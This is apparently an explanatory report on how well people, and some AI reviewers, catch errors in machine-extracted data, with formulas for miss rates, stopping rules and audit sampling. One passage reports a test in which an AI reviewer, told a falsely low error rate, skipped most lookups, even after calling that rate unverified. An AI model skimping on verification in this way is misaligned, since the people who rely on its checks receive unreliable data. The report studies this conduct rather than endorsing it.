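Harris and French regard the first figure as the best measure of the truth. Compared with it, the strong coders who saw the original answers found 14 percent fewer errors, and the experts who saw two sets of answers found 29 percent fewer. Any correct codes that verifiers wrongly marked as errors would offset some of the errors they missed, so they probably missed a larger share of the real errors than these percentages show.

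Some of the gap may come from ambiguity rather than poor checking. Many certificates allowed more than one reasonable code, and a verifier who sees a reasonable code has no reason to object to it, even if an expert working alone might have chosen another. Fields such as "job title" on a loan application are ambiguous in the same way, though account numbers are not.

The 14 percent is far better than the 50 percent in Lyberg and colleagues' experiments, and the conditions probably explain much of the difference. The verifiers in the death certificate study knew that they were part of a special project and that someone would review their work, whereas in an ordinary year verifiers knew that almost nobody would. Harris and French doubted that an office could reproduce the study's conditions every day without losing the savings that made dependent verification attractive. The first coders in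 both studies were people, so a checker's reliance on an earlier answer doesn't require faith in computers.

### Checking emissions figures credited to an AI

Beck and colleagues ran the experiment closest to checking extracted data. They recruited 2,784 people through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. Each person saw ten tables from company reports, one at a time. A statement above each table gave the AI's value for the company's greenhouse gas emissions in a certain year and category, and participants had to decide whether it was correct. The value and the table stayed on the screen together, as they would on a payslip form.

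The researchers chose the values by hand instead of using an AI, so that they could control which were wrong. They copied the kinds of mistakes that language models had made on similar tables. Some values came from the wrong year or the wrong emissions category, and some had altered digits. Others were in the table but broke a rule shown on the participants' screens, for example that a figure must cover the whole company.

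Every participant saw the same three tables first. The researchers made all three values correct for half of the participants and all three wrong for the other half, to see whether a good or bad first impression of the AI would last. They scored participants only on the next seven tables, where four values were wrong and three were right.

The participants caught 82 percent of the altered digits and about 77 percent of the values from the wrong cell, but only 31 percent of the values that broke a rule. They also rejected some correct values. In one table, only 21 percent accepted the correct value, which they could recognize as correct only if they knew about two ways of accounting for purchased electricity.

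Participants judged about two thirds of the seven values correctly. That is weak for a task with the answer in plain view, since rejecting every value would have scored four out of seven, or 57 percent. The four wrong values covered all the kinds of mistake, so each catch rate is based on only one or two tables. Other tables could have given rather different rates. The large gap between rule errors and the rest is easier to trust than the five-point gap between digit errors and cell errors.

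The 82 percent detection rate is still worrying. Comparing two printed numbers ought to be very easy, and more than half of the scored values were wrong, so participants had no reason to think errors were rare. Yet they missed 18 percent of the altered digits. They were paid £1.95 for the task and trained only with a short tutorial, so a bank's staff may do better. But the result is evidence against assuming that people always notice a misread digit in clear print.

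In the study by Beck and colleagues, the first three tables made no difference to how people judged the others. Earlier research they cite had found that people rely more on a system if they see its strengths before its weaknesses. Three correct values may be too few to build trust. At 99 percent accuracy, a checker sees about a hundred correct values for each wrong one, and that longer record may affect trust differently.

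Half of the participants could win a £0.75 bonus if they were among the most accurate tenth, and this made no difference either. Perhaps the bonus was too small or seemed out of reach. People may also have been trying as hard as they could already, in which case money couldn't have helped them with rules they didn't understand.

#### What typing a correction did

Half of the participants had to type the right value whenever they marked one as wrong, while the other half only had to mark it. The abstract and the results give different impressions of the effect. According to the abstract, requiring corrections reduced engagement and made people more likely to accept wrong values. The abstract of the *Harvard Data Science Review* version, also called *Bias in the Loop*, likewise mentions that people made fewer corrections and accepted more wrong values.

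The results section shows that people who had to type corrections accepted more wrong values but rejected fewer correct ones. They were slightly more accurate overall, at 68 percent against 66, but this advantage disappeared when Beck and colleagues adjusted for differences in age, attitudes and time spent. The extra typing made people less willing to reject any value, which signal detection theory describes as a stricter decision threshold. With errors this common, the gains and losses in accuracy roughly cancelled.

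They wouldn't cancel in a real queue, where correct values far outnumber wrong ones. The organisation's overall accuracy might even rise while checkers missed more errors. Nearly all extraction forms require the checker to type the correct value, so most checkers already work under the condition that made people more reluctant. Beck and colleagues suggest having one group judge the values and another correct the ones the first rejects.

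#### Who caught more errors

A week before the task, 1,230 of the participants had answered six questions about their attitude to AI and automation. The sceptics caught more wrong values than people who liked AI and were more accurate overall, although they also rejected more correct values. Those who hadn't answered the questions, more than half of all participants, performed like the people who liked AI.

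This was the strongest pattern in the experiment. Beck and colleagues controlled for age, sex and ethnicity, but they didn't assign anyone an attitude, so something else about sceptics could explain it. If the pattern holds elsewhere, picking checkers from the staff most enthusiastic about the new software would be a mistake.

How long people take is little help in spotting careless checking. People spent an average of 54 seconds on tables with a wrong value and 55 on tables with a right one, and their times did not differ between correct and incorrect judgments.

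Two gaps in the design limit how far the experiment's results apply to an organisation with accurate software. Four of the seven values were wrong, so the experiment doesn't test how people check when errors are rare. It also had no group that saw the tables without a suggested value, so we can't tell how many of the misses came from trusting the supposed AI and how many people would have made anyway because they found the tables confusing. Beck and colleagues say they would have liked such a group but couldn't include one.

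### When the machine gets better

In *Effects of machine learning errors on human decision-making*, Matzen, Gastelum and colleagues (2024) did vary how often a machine was wrong. In their visual search task, people looked at ten letter-like shapes on a cloudy background and decided whether one was a perfect T. The others were Ts with off-centre crossbars. In most of the experiments, a blue square marked the shape that a machine learning model had supposedly identified as the target. As in the emissions study, the model was imaginary and the researchers decided where it would be wrong.

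A square around the wrong shape is the closest match here to a wrong prefilled value with its source marked on the page, because the person only has to look inside the square. When the model misses a T, there is no square, and the person has to search the whole picture, just as a checker has to search the whole page for an item when its field was wrongly left blank.

Without any help, 37 people found about 74 percent of the targets. A second experiment gave 208 people squares from models that were right between 50 and 95 percent of the time. Nobody learned whether their answers were correct. The second group came from workers with a record of high-quality work, yet when the model had overlooked a target, they found it less often than the unaided group did. This was true even of people with the worst model, which was wrong as often as it was right, so the rarity of errors can't explain it.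 People seem to have taken a missing square to mean that there was nothing to find.

In this experiment, people spotted the model's wrongly placed squares significantly less often when it was 95 percent accurate than when it was 50 percent accurate. The drop is easiest to see when compared with the later experiments, which used workers without the same record.

| Machine errors that people caught | Model 70% accurate | Model 80% accurate | Model 90% accurate |
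|---|---|---|---|
| Second experiment, square around a wrong shape | 94% | 97% | 89% |
| Second experiment, target with no square | 66% | 67% | 52% |
| Third experiment, only wrong squares | 78% | 74% | 64% |
| Third experiment, only missing squares | 48% | 43% | 37% |
| Fourth experiment, square around a wrong shape | 41% | 33% | 55% |
| Fourth experiment, target with no square | 28% | 20% | 30% |

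The fourth experiment's rows are for people who were told that all images mattered equally. In the third experiment, neither the fall from 78 to 64 percent nor the fall from 48 to 37 percent was statistically significant. In one version of that experiment, two thirds of the errors were wrong squares, and people caught more of those squares as the model improved, from 58 percent at 70 percent accuracy to 89 percent at 90 percent accuracy. The fourth and fifth experiments show no consistent fall. Together, the five experiments give moderate support to the idea that people catch a smaller share of a better machine's errors.

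The results are noisy partly because people differed so much. Most of those who saw only wrong squares caught nearly all of them, but in groups of roughly thirty, five people with the 70 percent model and eleven with the 90 percent model accepted nearly all of them. Those who accepted wrong squares also answered faster, which suggests that they hadn't looked inside. An average catch rate of 64 percent can therefore combine people who check with people who have stopped checking. If document checkers split in the same way, few people in an office would have a miss rate close to its average.

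Matzen and colleagues also asked the participants how accurate they thought the model was. Among people who had the 50 percent model, those who overrated it were right on 67 percent of the images where it had made a mistake, while those who judged its accuracy correctly were right on 85 percent. Trust may have caused the misses, or people may have overrated the model because they didn't notice its mistakes.

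#### How much the people added

People with the 50 percent model answered correctly on 87 percent of the images, and this rose steadily to 97 percent for people with the 95 percent model. But a person who never looked at the shapes and answered "yes" whenever there was a square would also have scored well. We can calculate that person's score from the counts of each kind of error in the second experiment.

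| Model accuracy | Score from blindly following the squares | What people scored |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 67% | 87% |
| 70% | 80% | 91% |
| 80% | 87% | 93% |
| 90% | 93% | 96% |
| 95% | 97% | 97% |

The blind follower does better than the model's stated accuracy because a square around the wrong shape still gives the right answer if there is a T elsewhere in the picture. People added 20 percentage points with the worst model and almost nothing with the best. They caught some of the best model's mistakes, but must have lost about as many points by getting other images wrong.

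A checker of extracted data can end up in the same position. If 1 percent of the values are wrong, and the checker catches 70 percent of them but spoils 0.7 percent of the correct values, the data are no more accurate than before. Checkers who return to the page before changing anything will spoil fewer. Even then, the more accurate the software, the more careful a checker has to be to improve the data.

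### Doctors and a machine's mistakes

Most of the evidence on trained professionals comes from medicine. Dratsch and colleagues had radiologists read mammograms alongside an AI's suggested category, which was sometimes wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews such work and finds that readers' accuracy fell sharply when the AI's suggestion was wrong or when it missed a cancer. Sánchez rates the evidence of harm as weak because it comes from single studies or from small or non-randomised ones. In one trial the review covers, a model's wrong advice misled even physicians trained in how AI works.

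The same review describes strong evidence that AI helps. In a Swedish trial of about 106,000 women, AI-supported reading of mammograms found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for standard reading by two people, and cut the reading work by 44 percent. Cancer is about as rare in screening as errors are in good extracted data, but the trial does not by itself prove that a reliable machine removes the low-prevalence effect.

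An AI can point a radiologist to a cancer, but a document checker is looking for the machine's own mistakes, which the machine can flag only if it has low confidence in those values. The relevant comparison for document checkers is therefore with radiologists whose AI gave a wrong suggestion, and those radiologists did badly. Matzen and colleagues cite several earlier studies in which people using computer-aided detection were very likely to miss a target that the computer had failed to mark.

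Biro and colleagues (2025) studied a task closer to office work than radiology is. Twenty primary care doctors reviewed AI-drafted replies to patients' messages. Each doctor saw 18 messages, and four of the drafts contained errors (PcMED Project, *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses to Patient Portal Messages?*). According to the medical reference service Epocrates, 13 to 15 of the 20 doctors (65 to 75 percent) failed to deal adequately with the errors.

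The doctors were experienced and more than a fifth of the drafts were wrong, so neither ignorance nor extreme rarity of errors can explain so many misses. But judging a fluent letter is harder than comparing a number with a page. The doctor has to recall or look up what is missing or untrue, as a checker does with a field that needs a rule, and nothing in a well-written letter shows where to look. With only four faulty drafts and 20 doctors, the exact miss rate is uncertain.

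Some evidence points the other way. The review *For the record* (2026) reports that human review reduced clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6 to 7.8 percent. With drafts that bad, reviewers expect and find errors on nearly every page. The review adds that omissions may be particularly hard to spot, since nothing on the page is wrong. However, the doctors in Biro and colleagues' study caught few omissions or factual errors, and Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) note in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* that the doctors caught the two at about the same rate.

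People also follow a machine's wrong answers when they are given only its hardest cases. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) looks at 122 questions that a model answered with low confidence, 76 of them wrongly. People who saw the model's answers adopted the wrong ones more often than not. Some of them might have made the same mistakes alone, since the questions were hard. Still, an organisation that sends only low-confidence fields to a person shouldn't assume that the person will correct the errors.

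### Data extraction in systematic reviews

Researchers who write systematic reviews, which combine all the studies on a question, copy hundreds of numbers from published papers into tables. The work is skilled and tedious, and some researchers now have a language model copy the numbers and check its output themselves. This checking is the professional task most like checking a payslip or an invoice.

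Gartlehner and colleagues (2025) compared this method with extraction by people alone, inside reviews that were already under way. The two methods were about equally accurate, and the one with AI was faster. That is useful to a review team planning its time, but it doesn't show how many of the model's errors the checkers caught. If a model gets 90 percent of items right and the checked data are 95 percent right, the checkers caught half of the errors, assuming they introduced no new ones. If the model got 94 percent right, the same final figure would mean they caught only one in six. To distinguish these cases, a trial has to report how accurate the data were before checking and record what the checkers did with each wrong value.

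Macnamara discusses a study by Jansen and colleagues (2025) in which eight language models together took less than an hour to extract hundreds of thousands of data points, work that would take a person more than 6,500 hours. The models' accuracy ranged from high to low depending on the item and was consistently below that of people. Anyone who uses language models to save thousands of hours is unlikely to spend thousands of hours checking the output. Macnamara points out that nobody has yet evaluated how researchers can best take responsibility for what the AI extracts, and cites work in which people who felt more responsible for an outcome relied more on the algorithm. Telling checkers that they are accountable may therefore not make them check more carefully.

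### What nobody has measured

None of these experiments tested people on extracted data in which 1 or 2 percent of the values were wrong, and such an experiment may not exist. The most accurate imaginary model in Matzen and colleagues' study was wrong 5 percent of the time, and the task was to search for Ts. The death certificate coders made mistakes at a similar rate, about 4 percent, but the researchers didn't vary that rate, and the first answers came from people, not a machine.

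Comparing these studies can't fill the gap, because their tasks differ more than their error rates do. In Biro and colleagues' study, doctors failed to fix about 70 percent of the errors when 22 percent of the drafts were wrong. In Matzen and colleagues' study, the better workers missed only 11 percent of the wrongly placed squares when the model was wrong 10 percent of the time. In Beck and colleagues' study, participants missed 69 percent of the rule errors in a set where most of the values were wrong. How hard a mistake is to recognise seems to matter at least as much as how often mistakes occur.

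One obstacle is time. Beck and colleagues' participants spent about 48 seconds on each of the later tables. At that speed, and with 1 percent of values wrong, a person would need almost 27 hours to encounter 20 errors. Few laboratories can pay volunteers for that long. An organisation that already employs checkers could collect the same data in a week of ordinary work, if it knew which values were wrong.

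A second question is still open: how much do trust in the machine and the rarity of its errors each contribute to the errors that checkers miss? Changing only the error rate couldn't answer this, because a more reliable machine also makes errors rarer. Separating the two effects would take at least four groups of checkers. Two groups would see prefilled values, with 1 percent wrong for one and 20 percent wrong for the other. The other two would work at the same error rates but would read the source and commit to a value before seeing the machine's.

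If the groups who read the source first still missed more errors at 1 percent prevalence, rarity alone would be the cause, and hiding the machine's value would not be enough to solve the problem. If only the groups with prefilled values missed more, the suggestion would be the cause, and blind re-entry would be the obvious thing to try. Macnamara proposes a related trial for systematic reviews, in which skilled researchers would be randomly assigned to work with an AI as an assistant, an independent second coder, or a judge, or to work without AI.

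## How many wrong values get through, and how to measure it

A lender has to live with the wrong values that are still in its database after checking, and the miss rate gives only part of that number. Some of these escaped errors are wrong values that the checker passed. Others are correct values that the checker changed by mistake. If *p* is the share of extracted values that are wrong, *m* the miss rate, *f* the false alarm rate, and *w* the chance that a needless correction is itself wrong, then

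escaped error rate = *p* × *m* + (1 − *p*) × *f* × *w*

Suppose a checker reviews 40,000 values, with *p* at 1 percent, *m* at 30 percent, *f* at 0.5 percent and *w* at 20 percent. The checker passes 120 of the 400 wrong values. It also tries to correct 198 of the 39,600 right values and makes about 40 of them wrong. That leaves 160 wrong values, or 0.40 percent. The checker caught 70 percent of the original errors, but the total fell by only 60 percent because of the new ones.

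The formula assumes that a checker who catches a real error always types the right value. If checkers typed a wrong value for one in twenty of the 280 real errors they caught, 14 more errors would get through.

Checkers do make needless corrections. At Distributed Proofreaders, volunteers compare machine-read text of old books with images of the pages, which is close to what a document checker does. Distributed Proofreaders' *Confidence in Page Algorithm* describes an experiment in which volunteers proofread the same books up to ten times. The number of changes never reached zero but levelled off at roughly 0.05 to 0.1 percent of words, because volunteers kept changing things that were already right, mostly hyphens and ellipses. In the example above, *f* × *w* is 0.1 percent, which is at the top of that range, though the rate for fields on a payslip may differ from the rate for words in a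 book.

The table keeps *f* at 0.5 percent and *w* at 20 percent and shows the escaped error rate for different values of *p* and *m*.

| Wrong before checking | 10% missed | 30% missed | 70% missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.60% | 1.60% | 3.60% |
| 2% | 0.30% | 0.70% | 1.50% |
| 1% | 0.20% | 0.40% | 0.80% |
| 0.1% | 0.11% | 0.13% | 0.17% |

The last column is plausible because it is close to the share of errors that doctors missed in AI-drafted messages, according to figures that Fox and colleagues cite.

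In the bottom row, checking makes the data worse in every column, because the checker introduces more errors than they remove. If the checker misses 30 percent of the errors, this happens when fewer than about 0.14 percent of the extracted values are wrong. In practice *f* would probably fall too, since people who rarely see errors become more reluctant to report one, and that would lower this threshold.

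### Can better extraction leave worse data?

Because of the low-prevalence effect, more accurate software can leave more errors in the final data, but only if the checkers' miss rate rises by a larger factor than the software's error rate falls.

If software gets 5 percent of values wrong and the checker misses 20 percent of those errors, 1.0 percent of values stay wrong. If better software gets 1 percent wrong and the checker misses 30 percent of the errors, 0.3 percent stay wrong. The checker would have to miss every error the better software made for the two results to be equal. These figures leave out correct values that the checker changes by mistake.

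A small improvement in accuracy is riskier than a large one. Going from 98 to 99 percent accuracy halves the errors, so the final data get worse if the miss rate more than doubles. For example, if a checker misses 10 percent of errors at 98 percent accuracy and 30 percent at 99 percent, the share of wrong values in the final data rises from 0.20 to 0.30 percent.

Laboratory results make a jump of that size look unlikely. When hazards fell from 10 percent of road clips to 1 percent, drivers' miss rate rose from 36.6 to 56.9 percent, but the share of all clips with a missed hazard still fell from about 3.7 to 0.6 percent. The airport phone game comes closest to an exception. Its miss rate rose about ninefold, from 8 to 73 percent, while the target items became at least 6.7 times rarer, so the total number missed could have risen or fallen.

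The records of Distributed Proofreaders allow a rough test on real pages. Volunteers found a smaller share of the errors when a text had few of them. The project's analysts suggest that the errors left in clean texts are of harder kinds, that people get bored when there is little to find, or both. They also fitted a curve that predicts how many words a second round of proofreading will change from how many the first round changed. By that curve, when the first round changed 10 percent of words, the second changed about 1.6 percent, and when the first changed 1 percent, the second changed about 0.37 percent. So the cleaner text had a larger share of its errors left after the first round, but less than a quarter as many errors per word.

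This work is preliminary and uses data from 2008. Its weakness is that the second-round changes include needless ones and omit every error that both rounds missed. But it is one of very few studies of real checking of text against its source, and its results are consistent with the arithmetic.

The best-known evidence for the opposite view comes from hiring. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua paid 181 professional recruiters to review 44 job applications each and decide whom to interview based on mathematical ability alone. The applications came from an international skills survey, so each candidate's true ability was known. Some recruiters worked without help, while others got recommendations that they knew were right about 75 percent, 85 percent or 100 percent of the time. The recruiters learned whether each decision was right for the first 12 applications, but not for the 32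 that counted.

Recruiters with the 75 percent accurate system outperformed those with the 85 percent accurate system, spent longer on each application and opened more of its sections. The difference in performance was statistically significant on a ten-point score that combined the decision with the recruiter's confidence, but not on whether the decision was right. Experienced recruiters accounted for most of the advantage, and recruiters with the perfect system performed best.

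Dell'Acqua's result fits the condition above. Lowering the error rate from 25 to 15 percent reduces errors by a factor of only 1.7, so people don't have to relax very much to cancel the gain. The result is weak evidence about a move from 5 to 1 percent, which cuts errors fivefold. It also comes from recruiters, who can't look up the right answer, which document checkers usually can do.

More accurate software can lead to more undetected errors if the organisation uses it on many more documents. In *Flow-by-Flow*, Naito (2026) writes the number of undetected errors as volume × error rate × the share undetected, so failures increase if volume grows faster than the error rate falls. If 5 percent of values are wrong and checkers miss 20 percent of those, 10,000 values leave 100 undetected errors. If 1 percent are wrong and checkers miss 30 percent of those, 40,000 values leave 120. Naito is concerned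 with patent offices, courts and journals, where anyone can submit and reviewers run out of time. A lender has more control over its intake, but it may respond to better software by cutting the number of checkers, which would also reduce the time spent on each value.

### Fewer errors caught per hour

The return on the checker's time clearly falls as extraction improves. Suppose a checker who costs $30 an hour compares 600 values an hour. If 5 percent of the values are wrong and the checker misses 20 percent of those errors, the checker catches 24 an hour, at $1.25 each. If 1 percent are wrong and the checker misses 30 percent of the errors, the checker catches about four an hour, at roughly $7 each. Most of that increase comes from the rarity of errors, since even a perfect checker would catch only six an hour, at $5 each.

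Clinical trial staff traditionally compare the study database with patients' medical records, a job called source data verification. *Source Data Verification (SDV) quality in clinical research* reports estimates that this accounts for 25 to 40 percent of the cost of a trial. The organisers of the I-SPY COVID trial, which tested drugs for severe COVID-19, skipped source data verification while patients were enrolling and relied on short daily checklists and central monitoring. One funder later required it for 333 of the 1,111 patients.

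In *Systematic data capture reduces the need for source data verification* (Abbasi, Liu and colleagues, 2025), staff re-checked 340,532 fields and changed 1,234 of them, or 0.36 percent. The work took 61,073 hours and cost $6.1 million, or about 49 hours and $4,900 per change. No patient's recorded outcome changed between recovery and death. The recorded day of recovery changed in nine cases, and staff added two previously unrecorded adverse events.

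Abbasi and colleagues ran the trial and argue for dropping this kind of verification, so they had a stake in the result. The 0.36 percent is the share of fields that staff changed, and the share that were wrong could be higher. If staff missed 30 percent of the errors, about 0.5 percent of fields were wrong. At under six fields an hour, they can't have spent most of their time comparing values. Much of it probably went on finding records and documenting the work. A checker with the payslip already on screen would need far less time per error caught, but the trial still shows how much time checking can take when very few values are wrong.

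### When checking stops paying

If each caught error costs more as errors get rarer, at some point catching one costs more than it saves. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) calculates where that point is. The paper is an October 2026 preprint by a single independent researcher, who acknowledges that most of its mathematics comes from the theory of searching for lost objects.

In the model, a document contains an error with probability *q*. The time needed to find an error varies randomly around a mean of *κ* minutes, and the chance of finding it within *V* minutes is 1 − e^(−*V*/*κ*). Repairing an error the checker finds takes *R* minutes. An error the checker misses takes up *c* minutes of somebody's time later.

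Consider a checker who has looked for a while and found nothing. Let *r* be the chance that the document had an error at the start and that the checker would still not have found it. One more minute of looking finds it with probability *r*/*κ* and saves *c* − *R* minutes. The extra minute is worth spending as long as *r*(*c* − *R*)/*κ* is greater than 1, so the sensible checker stops when *r* has fallen to

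*q*† = *κ*/(*c* − *R*)

The starting error rate, *q*, doesn't appear in that expression. It affects how long the checker looks, which is *κ* ln(*q*/*q*†) minutes, but every checker who follows the rule and knows the true error rate stops at the same remaining risk. If *q* is already below *q*†, looking is never worthwhile, and every error gets through.

Lijo's example uses *κ* = 5, *R* = 10 and *c* = 600, which gives a break-even error rate of 0.85 percent. A payslip is quicker to check and usually cheaper to put right. Suppose finding an error takes a minute on average, fixing it takes half a minute, and an escaped error costs 25 minutes. The break-even rate is then about 4.1 percent of payslips. For payslips with 40 fields and independent errors, the model gives these results:

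| Field-level accuracy | Payslips with an error | Time spent checking each | Payslips with an error afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 55% | 2.6 minutes | 4.1% |
| 99% | 33% | 2.1 minutes | 4.1% |
| 99.9% | 3.9% | none | 3.9% |

In this model, a large improvement in the software saves time but hardly improves the final data, because the miss rate rises by exactly the factor by which errors become rarer. In the test above, a rise of that size is the dividing line between better and worse data.

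The constant escape rate depends on assumptions that fit payslips imperfectly. The model has no false alarms and allows only one error per document, while many payslips at 98 percent accuracy have two or more. It attributes every miss to not looking long enough, so it leaves out people who look straight at a wrong value and accept it. Lijo also shows that if the checker stops at the first error found instead of finishing the document, escapes rise slightly as the software improves, from 0.60 percent when 30 percent of documents contain an error to 0.84 percent when 2 percent do.

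If checkers in the model believe that errors are ten times rarer than they are, they check less and let through ten times as many. With Lijo's numbers, they save about 12 minutes of checking time per document but lose 33.5 minutes once the harm from the escaped errors is counted. If they believe that errors are ten times more common than they are, they lose only about 7 minutes. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026), which presents a related model, also finds that overestimating an AI leads workers to delegate too much and widens the range of conditions in which quality falls.

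### A test on AI reviewers

Lijo tested two of the predictions on AI reviewers, not people. Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 5.5 reviewed short briefs, each containing nine figures about three companies. In some briefs, Lijo had deliberately made one figure wrong, for example by transposing digits or using the figure from an earlier period. The reviewer could look up one line of a company's accounts at a time. Its instructions counted each lookup as three minutes and each missed error as ten hours, so looking up all nine lines was worthwhile only when more than 4.5 percent of briefs contained an error.

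When Lijo gave the reviewer the true error rate, it checked more as the rate rose. In 96 percent of reviews it looked up either nothing or everything, whereas the model of checking predicts a gradual increase. At an error rate of 2 percent, it looked up nothing in three quarters of reviews, and from 10 percent upwards it looked up all nine lines in every review.

Lijo then used 40 briefs from a set with a true error rate of 30 percent and told the reviewer model that the rate was 3 percent. The model looked up nothing in 29 of the 40 reviews. Wrong figures survived in 22.5 percent of the briefs, compared with none when the model was given the true rate. Adding an instruction to treat the stated rate as unverified barely helped. In 26 of 40 reviews, the model described the rate as unverified and then checked nothing.

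In all 20 cases where the reviewer looked up a line that exposed a wrong figure, it corrected the figure. This is its biggest difference from human checkers, who missed 18 percent of the altered digits in the emissions experiment even with the table in front of them. The experiment with the model reviewer supports the idea that a false belief about accuracy leads to less checking, but only in one model that was given explicit costs. It can't show how much less people would check. It also doesn't show how many wrong figures get through when errors are really rare, because the set with a 2 percent error rate happened to contain no wrong figures.

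### Re-checking a random sample

To apply any of these formulas, an organisation needs its own values of *p*, *m*, *f* and *w*. Both *f* and *w* are easy to get because the software logs every correction. Someone can check each one against the source and count how many were needless and how many of those were wrong.

A wrong value that the checker missed looks like any other accepted value, so someone has to look for misses among the accepted values. The direct method is to draw a random sample of them and have a second person type each one from the source before seeing what is in the database. The second person shouldn't know what the checker decided. The checker shouldn't know which documents will be sampled, because they would check those more carefully than usual and the measured miss rate would be too low.

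In the example at the start, the checker accepted 39,522 of the 40,000 values, and 120 of those were wrong. A re-check of 2,000 accepted values would find about six errors, which scales to about 119 among all the accepted values. The checker caught another 280 errors, so the estimated miss rate is 119/399, or 30 percent.

Because the count is only six, the true miss rate could be anywhere from about 13 to 48 percent by the usual calculation for rare events. Re-checking more values narrows this range. So does sampling more heavily where errors are likely, such as in bad scans, as long as the final calculation weights each group correctly.

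The second reader also misses errors, and if they overlook a fifth of those in the sample, the estimated miss rate drops from 30 to about 26 percent. They also have to check the values against the original document. *Quantifying Data Quality for Clinical Trials Using Electronic Data Capture* reports that audits comparing trial databases with the study's own forms found an average of 14 errors per 10,000 fields. Published comparisons with the original records, mostly from patient registries, found an average of 976. The two averages come from different sets of studies, but most of the mistakes evidently happened before anyone filled in the form.

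The count also depends on what the auditor regards as an error. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) had an AI model judge 1,295 suspected errors in AI-written medical notes. The model upheld 9.3 percent of them under strict instructions and 79.0 percent under lenient ones, with everything else the same. Strictness can affect the count for names and addresses, though not for account numbers, so whoever runs the audit should decide beforehand whether "Ltd" for "Limited" is an error.

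### Estimating from two checkers

A second method works without knowing the correct values. Two people check the same values separately, and the overlap between the errors they find is used to estimate how many errors both missed. The method is called capture-recapture because ecologists use it to estimate animal populations, by marking and releasing the animals they catch and then counting how many marked ones appear in a second catch. *Probabilities in Proofreading* (Polya, 1976) applied it to misprints. According to Cut the Knot's *Proofreading Example*, Chandra Sekar and Deming had published the same estimate in 1949, for counting births and deaths.

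Suppose the first checker finds 60 wrong values and the second finds 50, including 40 that the first also found. Those 40 are 80 percent of the second checker's 50, so the first checker apparently catches 80 percent of errors. If the first checker's 60 are 80 percent of all the errors, there are 75 in total. The two have found 70 between them (60 + 50 − 40), so about five remain. In Polya's notation, with *A* and *B* for the two counts and *C* for the overlap, the total is *AB*/*C* and the number remaining is (*A* − *C*)(*B* − *C*)/*C*. The estimated miss rates are 20 percent for the first checker and 33 percent for the second.

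Only confirmed errors should go into these counts, since two people rarely raise the same false alarm. *Estimating the rate of defects under imperfect sampling inspection* (2017) notes that the method needs only the totals, so errors found across hundreds of payslips can go into one calculation. If the checkers found no errors in common, *C* is zero and the formula gives no answer.

The estimate of missed errors assumes that the two checkers work independently. *Estimating Omissions from Searches* (2012) defines independence to mean that one searcher's finding an item doesn't affect the chance that the other finds it. This condition fails if the second checker works on values that the first has already corrected. It also fails when some errors are harder to see than others, which is much less obvious.

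In a hypothetical example, two people check data containing 100 wrong values. Sixty are garbled digits, which each checker catches 90 percent of the time. The other 40 are plausible values from the wrong place on the page, which each checker catches 10 percent of the time. On average, each checker finds 58 errors, 49 of which the other also finds. Together they find 67. The formula estimates a total of about 69, which would leave two undetected, but 33 remain. The estimate is too low because the checkers mostly find the same easy errors, and the formula treats a large overlap as evidence that each checker catches most of the errors.

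Tierney (1983), in *The hazards of optimal proofreading*, warned that conclusions from models with one fixed chance of detection can be "extremely misleading" if that chance varies between misprints. Distributed Proofreaders found strong evidence of such variation in its own data and concluded that Polya's formula underestimates the number of misprints.

AI reviewers also miss some of the same errors. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and had several AI systems look for them. The best system found 71, and all of them together found 93. The seven that no system found were all omissions, where Litvak had deleted something from the paper. A capture-recapture estimate based on those systems could not have accounted for that kind of error. Document checkers face the same problem when extraction software drops rows from a long list,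 because two people who look only at the filled-in boxes will both miss the dropped rows.

The estimate can also come out too high if one checker concentrates on digits and the other on dates, because they then find fewer of the same errors than they would by chance. But two people who do the same job on the same screen are much more likely to miss the same errors than to concentrate on different ones, so it is safest to treat the estimate as a minimum.

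### How many errors a measurement needs

A re-check can find no errors even when some values are wrong. If a share *q* of values is wrong, the chance of drawing *n* values without an error is (1 − *q*)ⁿ, which falls to 5 percent when *n* is about 3/*q*. It follows that after *n* values without an error, one can be 95 percent confident that the error rate is below about 3/*n*, which is known as the rule of three. Showing that the error rate is below 0.4 percent takes about 750 values in a row without an error, and showing that it is below 0.1 percent takes about 3,000.

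Lijo applies this rule to the decision to stop checking. With a break-even rate of 0.85 percent, 352 documents checked without an error justify leaving the rest unchecked. In the payslip example, with a break-even rate of 4.1 percent, 72 are enough. The result holds only for the kind of document in the sample, so the count starts again with a new supplier's layout or a new version of the model.

For the miss rate, what counts is the number of wrong values, not the number of values. To estimate *m* to within *d* either way with 95 percent confidence, a checker has to face about

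*n* = *m*(1 − *m*) × (1.96/*d*)²

wrong values. For a miss rate of around 30 percent and a margin of 10 points, that is 81. For a margin of 5 points it is 323. At 1 percent prevalence, 81 real errors are spread over about 8,100 values, and somebody has to establish the truth for all of them. Planted errors avoid this, because the organisers know where each one is, so 81 of them are enough. The result then describes the planted kind of error, though, and Litvak notes that nobody knows how well the errors in the psychology papers match those in real ones.

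Comparing two miss rates takes a larger sample than estimating one. For example, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise from 20 to 30 percent after a software upgrade, an organisation needs about 290 wrong values before the upgrade and 290 after it. If 1 percent of values are wrong, that means checking roughly 29,000 values each time, or 58,000 in all.

All these figures are calculated as if each wrong value were an independent test. If most of the 81 come from a few bad scans, or one person checked them all, they provide less information about the office as a whole. Spreading them over ten checkers gives a better estimate of the office's average miss rate, but each person sees too few for a reliable estimate of their own. If checkers with a true miss rate of 30 percent each see eight wrong values, about one in five will miss half or more, and about one in seventeen will miss none.

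## Planted errors and feedback

An organisation that plants errors to measure its miss rate may also lower that rate. Planted errors give checkers more wrong values to find, so errors seem more common. The organisation knows where each planted error is, so its software can tell a checker about a miss immediately, which it can't do for a real error that nobody has noticed. It also knows the type of each planted error, so it can find out, for example, that one checker misses swapped digits while another misses dates taken from the wrong line.

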